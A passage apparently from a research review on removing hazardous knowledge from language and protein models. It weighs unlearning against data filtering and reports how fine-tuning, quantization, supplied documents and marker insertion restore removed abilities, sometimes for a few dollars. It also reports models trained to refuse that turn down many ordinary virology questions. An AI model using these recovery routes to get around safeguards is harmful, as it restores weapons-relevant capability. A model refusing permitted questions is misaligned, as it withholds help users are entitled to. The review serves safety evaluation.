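The 88% figure includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing will still have a recovery rate of about 42%, because guessing alone would get 25% of the answers right on average. Xiao and colleagues used the same test in 2026, and the table shows how much of the original model's accuracy above that 25% came back. The best method is their combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU.

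| Facts | Original score | RMU after the attack | Share restored | Best method after the attack | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% | 91% | 31.6% | 20% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 64% | 26.4% | 4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 64.3% | 91% | 30.9% | 14% |

The shares are approximate because the original scores predate any fine-tuning. Still, the best method does far better than any method Deeb and Roger tested.

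Unlearning can look much more durable than it is if the test attack stops too early. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Qwen3-8B on 100 examples related to WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.8%. A standard unlearning method lowered the score to 38.9%, but 25 steps of fine-tuning raised it to 61.0%. With the paper's own method, LOCUS, the score was 44.5% after 25 steps and 58.4% after 100.

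Recovery tests can also exaggerate how much knowledge remained. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, took a model released before the TOFU benchmark and fine-tuned it on some of the benchmark's questions about invented authors. The model then did significantly better on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model pick the right option.

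Even a prompt can carry answers into a model. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that uses a computer-optimized string of 100 tokens, which can hold about 1,500 bits of information. Specifying the correct answers to 55% of WMDP's biology questions takes about 1,430 bits. To demonstrate the problem, they optimized a string on a copy of a model, one that had memorized the test. Putting that string before the questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although the ordinary model had not undergone unlearning.

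The remedy is to give the same treatment to an oracle model. Any gain that comes from the test itself should appear in the oracle too, so only the excess counts as recovered knowledge. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison for models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between items. *UNO* (2025) made a similar comparison with image generators. After identical fine-tuning, models that had unlearned a handwritten digit produced it less often than the oracle did, while models that had unlearned an attribute of faces produced it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as the oracle. These were single runs, but they suggest that success on one dataset is a poor guide to success on another.

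### When unrelated training brings knowledge back

The clearest sign that knowledge was suppressed rather than removed is that a model recovers it after training on data that could not have taught it. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning the model on five examples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4%. Five examples cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so nearly all of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

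Removed knowledge can return by accident when someone fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless examples can restore forgotten ones even when the two sets don't overlap, largely because their sentences have similar structure. If unlearning has taught a model to fail on sentences of a certain form, training it to answer other sentences of that form may reverse the unlearning.

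*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how the weights move during such a recovery, using small networks that had learned logical clauses. The researchers erased one clause and then fine-tuned the network on others, which revived the erased clause. Almost all of the relevant movement ran along the line of the original erasure, which suggests that the fine-tuning mostly reversed the erasure rather than disturbing the weights more or less at random.

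Not all unrelated data restores removed knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), irrelevant text failed to restore hazardous knowledge to models treated with methods similar to RMU. But fine-tuning on WMDP's biology material restored knowledge of cybersecurity, and vice versa. Neither material teaches the other subject, so the most likely explanation is that unlearning had suppressed both subjects through a shared mechanism, and that training on either one disabled it.

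Models trained on filtered data do not have this weakness, as O'Brien and colleagues found with Wikipedia text.

### Compressing the weights

Many people who download a model compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Quantization, the usual method, stores each weight with fewer digits. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) lists quantization among the ways that supposedly unlearned knowledge can return.

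Rounding explains why. Suppose unlearning changes one weight from 0.53 to 0.48 and another from 0.21 to 0.24. If the compressed model keeps only one decimal place, the weights round to 0.5 and 0.2 with or without unlearning, so the change is lost. Real quantization is more elaborate, but it can erase small changes in the same way. Unlearning methods often make small changes to protect a model's other abilities.

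Compression adds no information about the removed subject, so any knowledge that returns after compression must have survived in the weights. This should be much less of a problem for filtered models and for student models trained from random weights, since their lack of that knowledge does not depend on a small adjustment to a model that once had it.

### Protein models trained without viruses

Restoring a subject that a model never learned takes as much effort as teaching it. The most complete measurements come from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study of biological models published in October 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions.

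A protein is a chain of amino acids. A protein language model learns to predict amino acids hidden during training, much as a text model does with words. Scientists use these models to study and design proteins, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights.

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on a database of nearly 50 million protein sequences. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives elsewhere in nature, which together made up 4.8% of the database. Narrower filters removed all viral proteins (0.9%), only those of viruses that infect complex organisms such as animals and plants (0.26%), or only those of viruses that infect humans (0.11%). They trained every model on about 315 billion tokens.

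They tested the models on three tasks:

- filling in hidden amino acids
- ranking mutations by their effect, compared with laboratory measurements
- predicting which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made all the models worse at filling in viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. It clearly affected predictions of mutations' effects only in the two largest models. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Filtering also worsened predictions of contacts in viral proteins, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model.

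The effects behind these averages differed widely between viruses. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, the retrovirus family accounted for about 77% of the lost performance at filling in amino acids, among families with enough test sequences to compare. Filtering hardly affected the predictions about mutations for some other families. A developer who looked only at the average could overestimate how much filtering had weakened the model on a particular virus.

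The researchers then took the models trained with the strictest filter and fine-tuned them on the viral proteins it had removed. They counted an ability as recovered once a model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows their measurements converted into dollars, assuming, as they did, that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its maximum speed.

| Model size (weights) | Filling in viral proteins | Predicting effects of mutations |
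|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. By the usual rule of six calculations per weight per token, pretraining the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations), and undoing the filter took 14 to 24, less than 0.5% as much.

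The restored ability seems as useful as the original. After further training on laboratory data, the largest recovered model's predictions for viral proteins came within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's in correlation. A filtered model without the recovery step ended 0.063 lower. Recovery made a mid-sized model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but the loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones.

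The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their tests measure predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The prices also leave out the work of finding and preparing the sequences, which the researchers consider reasonable for protein models because most of the data is public. For the same reason, they suggest that developers may also need to restrict access to the models or the data.

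### What the price leaves out

The same study estimates that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. One fine-tuning run in that experiment took nearly 10 hours on an H200, a somewhat newer chip, which costs about $50 at $5 an hour.

That price covers only running the attack, which may not fully recover the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning of that length. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

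For language models, the data may cost much more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues used papers already collected by the creators of WMDP, whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble good material. Dangerous material could be harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers used in its place, but nobody has measured how a dataset's quality affects an attack's success.

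Low computing costs still matter to a developer choosing a safeguard, because one that makes an attack take ten times as long may only raise the attacker's bill from $5 to $50.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Filtering has a bigger effect on larger models in both proteins and language. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover the filtered knowledge. In the protein study, however, larger models needed a greater share to recover their ability to fill in viral proteins.

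Part of the disagreement comes from how much text the researchers used to train their models. Rathi and Radford increased the text roughly in proportion to model size, so they trained their largest model on about 30 times as much as their smallest. Even if recovery had taken 10 times as many tokens in the largest model, those tokens as a share of its training text would have been two-thirds lower than in the smallest. The protein models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so any increase in the tokens needed for recovery also increased the share.

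The training setup may not explain everything. In the protein study, larger models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning, but they also had more to regain, which outweighed the faster learning. The balance may be different for language models. In experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, as models grew, recovery took slightly fewer tokens after document filtering but more after token filtering.

The protein trend is also less certain for the largest model. The model with 3 billion weights needs 4.1 times as much computing per token as the one with 650 million. Dividing the computing it needed for recovery by 4.1 gives a range that overlaps with the smaller model's, so the two may have needed about the same number of tokens. The larger model's recovery took more computing at least partly because each token took more to process.

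Very large models would still cost more to restore. If the number of tokens stayed the same, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost $5,000 to $8,000, about 100 times as much as restoring the largest protein model. This is a rough extrapolation well beyond anything the researchers tested, and cheaper chips or better training methods would lower the cost.

### Working it out from neighbouring knowledge

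An attacker may not need data on the exact subject that the developer removed. Evo 2 is a model of DNA and RNA sequences whose developers left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version with seven billion weights on some of these viruses and tested it on related viruses that it had still never seen.

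Recovery depended heavily on how closely the viruses were related. When the unseen virus was a species from the same genus, 0.72 hours of fine-tuning on an H100, or about $3 at the price used above, was enough for the model to predict its sequences about as well as the harmless ones from its original training. When the researchers held out a whole genus, much longer fine-tuning closed only part of the gap in one experiment and made no significant difference in another. A filter may therefore give little protection unless it also covers subjects closely related to the hazardous one.

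Some useful information was available without fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, on Evo 2's internal activity. The probe predicted the effects of mutations, and how deadly influenza strains are in mice, about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. It learned from laboratory measurements on viruses, so not all of its knowledge came from Evo 2. But despite its filtered training data, Evo 2 had evidently learned general features of genes that also apply to viruses.

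The protein study separates these influences better because it has an unfiltered model for comparison. When the researchers fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations on one benchmark, and 33% on a set of less closely related proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Permitted data can therefore make up for some, but not all, of what a filter removes.

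OpenAI may have seen this in a language model. It had reduced the biology data used to train its open-weight model gpt-oss, and expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without that reduction. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), gpt-oss's biology results were in line with its general ability. It may have worked out answers from the science it still knew, or the reduction may have left enough biology in the data. More encouragingly, OpenAI also suggests the result may mean that an attacker would gain little from giving gpt-oss more biology text.

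### Documents placed before the model

The simplest way to supply missing knowledge is to put it in the prompt. Casper's list of requirements covers an attacker who does this by pasting in research papers. Many current systems can also search the web and read what they find.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of WMDP's hazardous papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial for one who has the abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed knowledge of the subject, but the models could still understand a text about it and use it to answer questions.

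Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely prevented it from using information supplied in the prompt, and the model often failed even when that information included the answer. But no tested combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

The test asks a filtered model to find an answer in a short abstract, which is much easier than combining several papers into a working plan, so it does not measure how much practical help the model could give. A model whose knowledge was removed by distillation or pruning could also use information in the text it is given, unless the removal damaged its ability to read scientific text, which most customers would want to keep.

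The developer of a hosted model can screen documents and search results before the model reads them, but someone running an open-weight model can skip that screening. Supplying removed knowledge through documents and search results requires no fine-tuning, so the computing costs given above do not apply.

### Why a failed attack does not prove absence

Recovering knowledge from a model is good evidence that the knowledge remained, provided the result is compared with a suitable oracle. If an attack fails, the knowledge may still be there, because longer training, different data or better settings might have recovered it.

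Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. After an extensive search over training settings, they restored accuracy to the level that the original model reached with fine-tuning. A team that tried only a few settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Feng and colleagues found that recovery usually took fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data, so an evaluator who uses a different format may underestimate how much knowledge remains.

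Deeb and Roger's test can miss knowledge that is still in the model. It works when a model hides many facts in a similar way, because learning to reveal some of them also reveals the others. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on four-fifths of them might leave the rest hidden. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another. Skills such as programming or working out why an experiment failed don't divide into independent facts, because practice on one problem helps with the next. Researchers therefore have no equally clean way to tell whether a model has recovered or newly learned the abilities that may matter most for misuse.

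Looking inside the model does not settle whether the knowledge is gone either. In *Beyond Forgetting*, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words failed to find the forgotten knowledge, yet fine-tuning brought it back. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much unlearning changes the weights' sensitivity to different kinds of text. On Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning with RMU changed it by 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for neighbouring text whose content the model was supposed to retain, and 0.2% for general text. They found that methods with similar forgetting scores can have very different effects inside a model, and cautioned that even a large change does not prove removal.

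Slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone either, because general damage to the model or training such as DETER's can also cause it. Evaluators can detect general damage by checking how fast the model learns an unrelated subject, but this check would not reveal resistance limited to the removed subject.

The strongest evidence that a model lacks certain knowledge combines failed attempts to recover it with a record of how the developer made the model. If the weights started from random numbers and the training data contained nothing on the subject, the model had no direct way to learn it. In practice, the developer knows only that a filter found nothing more to remove, and an evaluator who receives only the finished weights cannot check even that.

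## Which harmful knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge

Permanently removing an ability is of little use to a developer if the product then stops working. The damage depends on how much the product relies on the ability and on whether the ability consists of facts, a skill or a tendency.

### Facts, skills and tendencies

Casper distinguished between facts, skills and tendencies. Skills apply to cases the model has never seen, while tendencies are dispositions to behave in a certain way. A model can have the skill to deceive without the tendency to do so, just as an honest novelist can write convincing liars.

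Specialized facts are usually the easiest to remove, because few texts contain them and few tasks require them. This may be why Xiao and colleagues had more success with WMDP's biology questions than Proud and Fram had with Perl programming. Even with facts, separation is imperfect. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, methods that edit selected parts of a model assume that the targeted knowledge is cleanly isolated, which is only approximately true in large models.

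Training can change how a model tends to behave without removing any of its knowledge, and fine-tuning can usually reverse the change. Preventing misuse therefore depends more on whether a developer can remove the harmful facts and skills, and whether the product still works without them.

### Weapons-related biology

A coding assistant does not need virology, and a general assistant needs little specialized virology. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering out hazardous biology reduced its models' general ability only slightly, and Rathi and Radford found much the same with medicine, a far larger subject.

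Separation is harder in a product for biologists. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) compared how a language model with 14 billion weights represents WMDP's hazardous biology questions and ordinary virology questions from MMLU. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered and reduced each record to two numbers that captured as much of the variation as possible. On a plot of these numbers, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. Each original record had 5,120 numbers, so questions that overlap on the plot may be further apart in the model. Still, the result suggests that the boundary between the two groups is blurred.

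Labelling the text is also hard. Lee, Han and Yun scored sentences automatically by how closely they resembled descriptions of laboratory techniques. In a passage about the very common Epstein–Barr virus, the method marked a sentence about the immune cells that keep the virus under control. A filter that removed sentences like this one would remove immunology that a vaccine developer needs.

Unlearning can cause similar damage. When researchers applied RMU to a model and had it write its own answers, its accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 42.7% to 8.4%. The model was supposed to keep its knowledge of ordinary virology, but its accuracy on those questions also fell by more than a quarter, from 34.3% to 24.7%.

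A developer can probably remove specialized facts about weapons from a coding or general product without making it much less useful to customers. A hospital laboratory would lose some useful knowledge, and a vaccine research group might need the hazardous facts themselves. Most of the evidence is about facts rather than skills. Working out why a virology experiment failed is a skill that draws on general laboratory reasoning, and a model with a low WMDP score may still have it.

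### Offensive cybersecurity

Suppose a program stores a customer's name in a space that holds 16 characters but never checks the length. A longer name overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. A good coding assistant should notice this and add a check. An attacker looks for the same mistake, then works out how to overwrite the memory to take control of the program. Taking control requires extra knowledge, but finding the mistake is part of what customers pay a coding assistant to do.

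Lee, Han and Yun ran into this overlap when they applied their method to cybersecurity. Their list of terms that signal practical hacking includes "shellcode" and "rootkit", but also "printf" and "malloc", standard functions in the C programming language, and "gdb", a common debugging tool. They also had to add harmless security texts and questions to the training data, because otherwise the model would have tended to refuse legitimate security questions.

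The most informative attempt to separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge in a released model comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as the company increased its later training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot traced this rise to security-related text in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

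It then compared the filtered model with a version trained without the removal. In each test, the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. The targets included the Linux kernel. Within three attempts per task, the unfiltered model succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one on 81.0%. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

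The model remained good at ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These scores do not measure how much the removal reduced the model's programming ability, because they compare the filtered model with other products and not with its unfiltered version.

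The small effect on hacking has at least two plausible explanations. General programming knowledge may be enough for most of the skill. The removal may also have come too late, since Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which could already exploit software flaws. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much less well when it starts partway through training. Filtering security text from the start would help distinguish between the two explanations, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a model this capable.

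Moonshot had the limited goal of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company also argued that open models help organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing hacking skill from a model also removes this benefit for defenders.

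A test by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro still has strong hacking ability, even though Moonshot tried to reduce it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. No open-weight model had reached that level before, although neither model completed the hardest range. The result is consistent with Moonshot's aim of staying behind the leading closed models, but anyone can now download a model with this ability.

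Anthropic has tried something similar in a hosted model. ITPro quotes the company as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026 with separate safeguards to block dangerous requests. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, from the newsletter thezvi, summarizes Anthropic's own evaluation and rates the model ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but similar to it in cybersecurity. A successful selective reduction might produce this result, but without a comparison like Moonshot's, it is unclear whether Anthropic's effort caused it.

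### Manipulation

There is very little published work on removing the ability to manipulate people, and no laboratory seems to have reported a test like Moonshot's for persuasion. The argument that removing it would be difficult is therefore based mostly on what the ability consists of.

To manipulate someone, a model has to work out what the person believes, wants and fears, and then choose words that will change what they do. A tutor needs the same understanding to encourage a student who is about to give up, and a customer service bot needs it to calm an angry caller. A fraudulent charity appeal may even use the same words as a real one. They differ in whether the story is true and where the money goes, and a filter cannot detect either from the text.

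A model's tendency to manipulate is easier to separate from its useful functions than its skill at persuasion is. A developer can train a model not to deceive or pressure its users without removing anything customers should want. This training protects users, but it does much less to stop a fraudster who asks for a persuasive letter to send to someone else, because writing the letter requires only skill at persuasion.

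Removing a model's understanding of manipulation could also leave users less safe, because the model would be poor at warning them that a message claiming to be from their bank is probably a scam. Developers of conversational products will probably have to rely on training the model's behavior and monitoring its use instead.

### Harm assembled from harmless pieces

Even when a dangerous subject can in principle be separated from useful knowledge, a developer cannot always remove it by deleting the documents about it. Suppose the museum from the earlier examples deletes every document that gives the location of its secret store in York. The remaining text includes a driver's schedule, in which a van leaves Leeds and heads east on the A64 for 45 minutes, and an invoice for flood doors at the museum's warehouse on the River Ouse. A model that has learned from both documents, and from an ordinary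 atlas, could work out the location.

A filter that judges one document at a time would likely keep the schedule and the invoice, because neither appears harmful alone. Checking combinations is impractical, because a corpus of 100 million documents contains about five quadrillion pairs, and a harmful conclusion may need more than two documents. Removing every document that could contribute to a harmful conclusion would remove much of ordinary science or programming. A textbook on operating systems, for example, is useful to an attacker because it explains how computers work.

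The protein models trained without viral data support this concern. The largest one closed part of its performance gap on viral mutations using only laboratory data about non-viral proteins.

Removing training documents that explicitly describe dangerous procedures can still help. A model that has memorized a procedure can recite it, while one that has only the pieces must find them and combine them correctly, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. If it does this in written reasoning, the company hosting it also has more chances to notice the misuse.

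A narrow whitelist would also remove much dangerous knowledge that nobody had recognized as dangerous, but it would keep any that the product needs. For example, a coding model will always contain a good deal of knowledge about how software fails.

### Whether a model must know a danger to refuse it

Another objection is that removing knowledge of a danger could make a model less safe, because it might not recognize a dangerous request. Studies of toxic text, such as insults and slurs, give this some support. Rathi and Radford cite several in which models trained on less toxic text produced less of it, but were worse at identifying it and harder to train to respond well to toxic requests. One proposed explanation is that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can target it more precisely.

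Rathi and Radford tested whether the same was true of medicine. They fine-tuned chat models of 1.8 billion weights, some trained on filtered data, to refuse consumer health questions while still answering ordinary requests. They then tried new questions of both kinds and repeated the training with three random seeds.

| Training data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
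|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Medical tokens removed | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens masked in training | Slightly below the baseline | Very few |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Nearly as often as health questions |

The models with the least medical knowledge were the easiest to train to refuse medical questions. Filtering whole documents had the opposite effect and left the model poor at identifying which requests to refuse, so the benefit depends on how the developer filters.

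Rathi and Radford think that token filtering makes the task easier because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Medical terms are unfamiliar to a model that never trained on them. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words for a different purpose, so a model has to identify that purpose to recognize the text as toxic.

This explanation also predicts a weakness, which they found when they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell neurology from infectious disease. The classifiers struggled with the filtered models, although they could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as with the unfiltered model. A developer could teach a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to teach it to refuse only some kinds.

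The objection is therefore strongest when the danger comes from a harmful use of ordinary knowledge, as it does in most manipulation and much hacking, and weakest when the danger is a distinct subject. Manipulation and hacking abilities are also the hardest to remove without damaging the product. A company that hosts a model can partly avoid the problem by screening requests with a separate model that has more knowledge.

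### Token Inoculation

Lee, Han and Yun accept the objection. Their method, Token Inoculation (July 2026), teaches a model hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, but trains the model to use that knowledge only after a special marker. The company hosting the model controls the marker and never inserts it for the public.

To decide which sentences to mark, the researchers convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average these lists for 1,000 sentences about laboratory techniques and for 1,000 about clinical medicine. If a is the direction from the clinical average to the laboratory one, scaled to length 1, and e is the list for a new sentence, the hazard score is

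h = (e · a) / ‖e‖

The score is close to 1 when the sentence points in the laboratory direction and is negative when it points the other way. Training then has two stages:

1. The model trains on 5,000 papers from WMDP's hazardous biology collection and 10,000 Wikipedia documents. The marker comes before every hazardous sentence that scores above 0.15, which is about 40% of the sentences in the collection.
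2. The model trains on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker placed just before the correct answer, on 500 of the same questions with no marker and a refusal, and on about 7,000 ordinary examples.

Training never teaches the model to produce the marker. The model learns both the answer and the refusal for the same question, so the researchers expect it to refuse based on what the answer would contain, not just on the subject.

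On Qwen2.5-14B, this lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong. The average on three groups of MMLU subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training without the marked answers cut that average to 47.9%.

The researchers also had models write their own answers. Three other language models then judged whether each answer to a hazardous question contained details that could help someone make a biological weapon. The "usable details" column counts answers that at least one judge flagged.

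| Method | Hazardous questions: correct | Refused | Usable details | Ordinary virology: correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training alone | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |

The RMU model answered nearly all the hazardous questions, mostly incorrectly, but some of its wrong answers still contained dangerous details. A model that can recognize a hazardous question has the advantage of being able to refuse it. Refusal training alone was safer than Token Inoculation on the hazardous questions but considerably less useful on ordinary ones.

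With Token Inoculation, the model still refused almost a third of ordinary virology questions. The method also worked less well on other models. On Llama 3.1-8B, the MMLU average fell from 71.9% to 56.2%, and the score on hazardous knowledge was still 30.2%.

A further experiment tested whether knowing more helps a model refuse more precisely. Lee, Han and Yun varied the share of correct answers among the marked training examples from 30% to 100%. They measured precision as

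selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on virology / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

For the written answers in the table, this is 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for refusal training alone. Across 24 training runs in a multiple-choice version, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective, with a correlation of 0.54. This supports the objection, but the less knowledgeable models had trained on wrong answers, which may affect a model differently from never having seen the subject. The correlation is also compatible with Rathi and Radford's result. A model can learn to refuse a whole subject without knowing it, but seems to need some knowledge to distinguish dangerous questions from similar harmless ones.

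The method's main weakness is that all the knowledge stays in the model. When the researchers started the model's reply with the marker, the score on hazardous questions rose to 80.4%, slightly above the original model's. Typing the marker into a question doesn't unlock the knowledge, because the model has learned to respond to it only in its own reply. On Llama, typing it made the model refuse almost everything. But someone with the weights can insert the marker into the reply without any fine-tuning. The researchers exclude such attackers from their claims and acknowledge that an open-weight release would need other defenses.

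Token Inoculation is therefore an alternative to removal only for hosted models. It suits a company that serves biologists and can keep its weights secure. For a model that anyone can download, it provides much less protection than filtering.

### Removal as a tool for censorship

A developer who can remove knowledge of weapons can use the same methods to remove knowledge of a massacre or an opposition party. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make AI models safer are unintentionally building tools for censors. Ball and Hackemann define misuse narrowly, as uses that violate internationally recognized human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users.

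According to reporting from 2024, Chinese companies filter politically "problematic" material out of training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords, much as the filter in *Deep Ignorance* starts with a list of biological terms. Censorship of public text can also affect models whose developers didn't intend to censor them. Several Western models give more censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because censorship has shaped much of the available text in that script.

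Ball and Hackemann rank filtering as the most expensive and most thorough form of control. Instructing a model to avoid a topic costs less, but a clever prompt may get around the instruction. Some people see such jailbreaks as a safeguard for freedom, like software that evades internet blocks. Removal takes away that safeguard, because no prompt can draw out what the model never learned. This makes removal attractive for preventing weapons misuse, but it would also make it attractive to a censor.

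They do not want this research to stop, because they think it prevents serious harm. Instead, they propose several measures:

- Developers should disclose their training policies and data, at least to independent auditors.
- Researchers should build tests for missing information and political bias that cover many countries and work without the developer's cooperation.
- Governments should prevent a few companies or countries from dominating the supply of models.
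- Schools should teach people how AI models can censor and manipulate, and researchers should discuss the misuse of their own methods more seriously.

Ball and Hackemann consider the reply that governments have simpler ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models. Keyword filtering is also an old technique that does not depend on safety research. These points weaken the claim that safety research makes much difference to censorship, though better classifiers could help a censor remove viewpoints that a keyword list would miss.

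Censoring a political topic by removing it from a model would often remove much more useful knowledge than removing a specialized laboratory technique would. Political events and ideas appear throughout history, journalism, fiction and everyday conversation. A filtered model can still use a document that someone gives it, so this kind of censorship works best where the state also controls what people can read.

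These points do not remove the danger, especially in countries where the state does have that control. But they strengthen the case for disclosing what was removed, which a censor has good reason to keep secret. A developer can name the areas of virology it removed without publishing the virology itself, and outside testers can then check whether anything else is missing.

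## Whether removal reduces misuse

Suppose a developer removes hazardous biology from a model, and its score on WMDP's biology questions falls from 65% to 27%. The drop is evidence only that the model knows less about the subject. To show that the model would give less help to someone trying to make a weapon, the developer needs experiments in which people use it. Whether fewer people will come to harm also depends on what people do when the model fails to help them. Nearly all the research on removal measures only what the model can do by itself.

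### From test scores to useful help

By early 2025, language models outscored most biology experts on some written tests. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. These questions are closer to laboratory work than WMDP's, but *BioTIER* (2026), a paper introducing a test of refusals in biology, distinguishes them from uplift studies, which measure whether AI changes what people can do.

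Two uplift studies from February 2026 tested models of about the same generation as o3. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The participants worked entirely on computers, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those who could use leading language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

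Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do biology work in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading language models with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

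Nine people finished, which is too few to tell whether the models helped. Other results were more favorable to the models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The combined estimate for all tasks is that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models explained routine procedures well but often gave wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

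A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. The difference between 4.16 and 1.4 is still what one would expect if untrained people mainly lack skill rather than knowledge, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests they often do. For example, a user still needs skill to keep cells free of contamination after a model has explained how.

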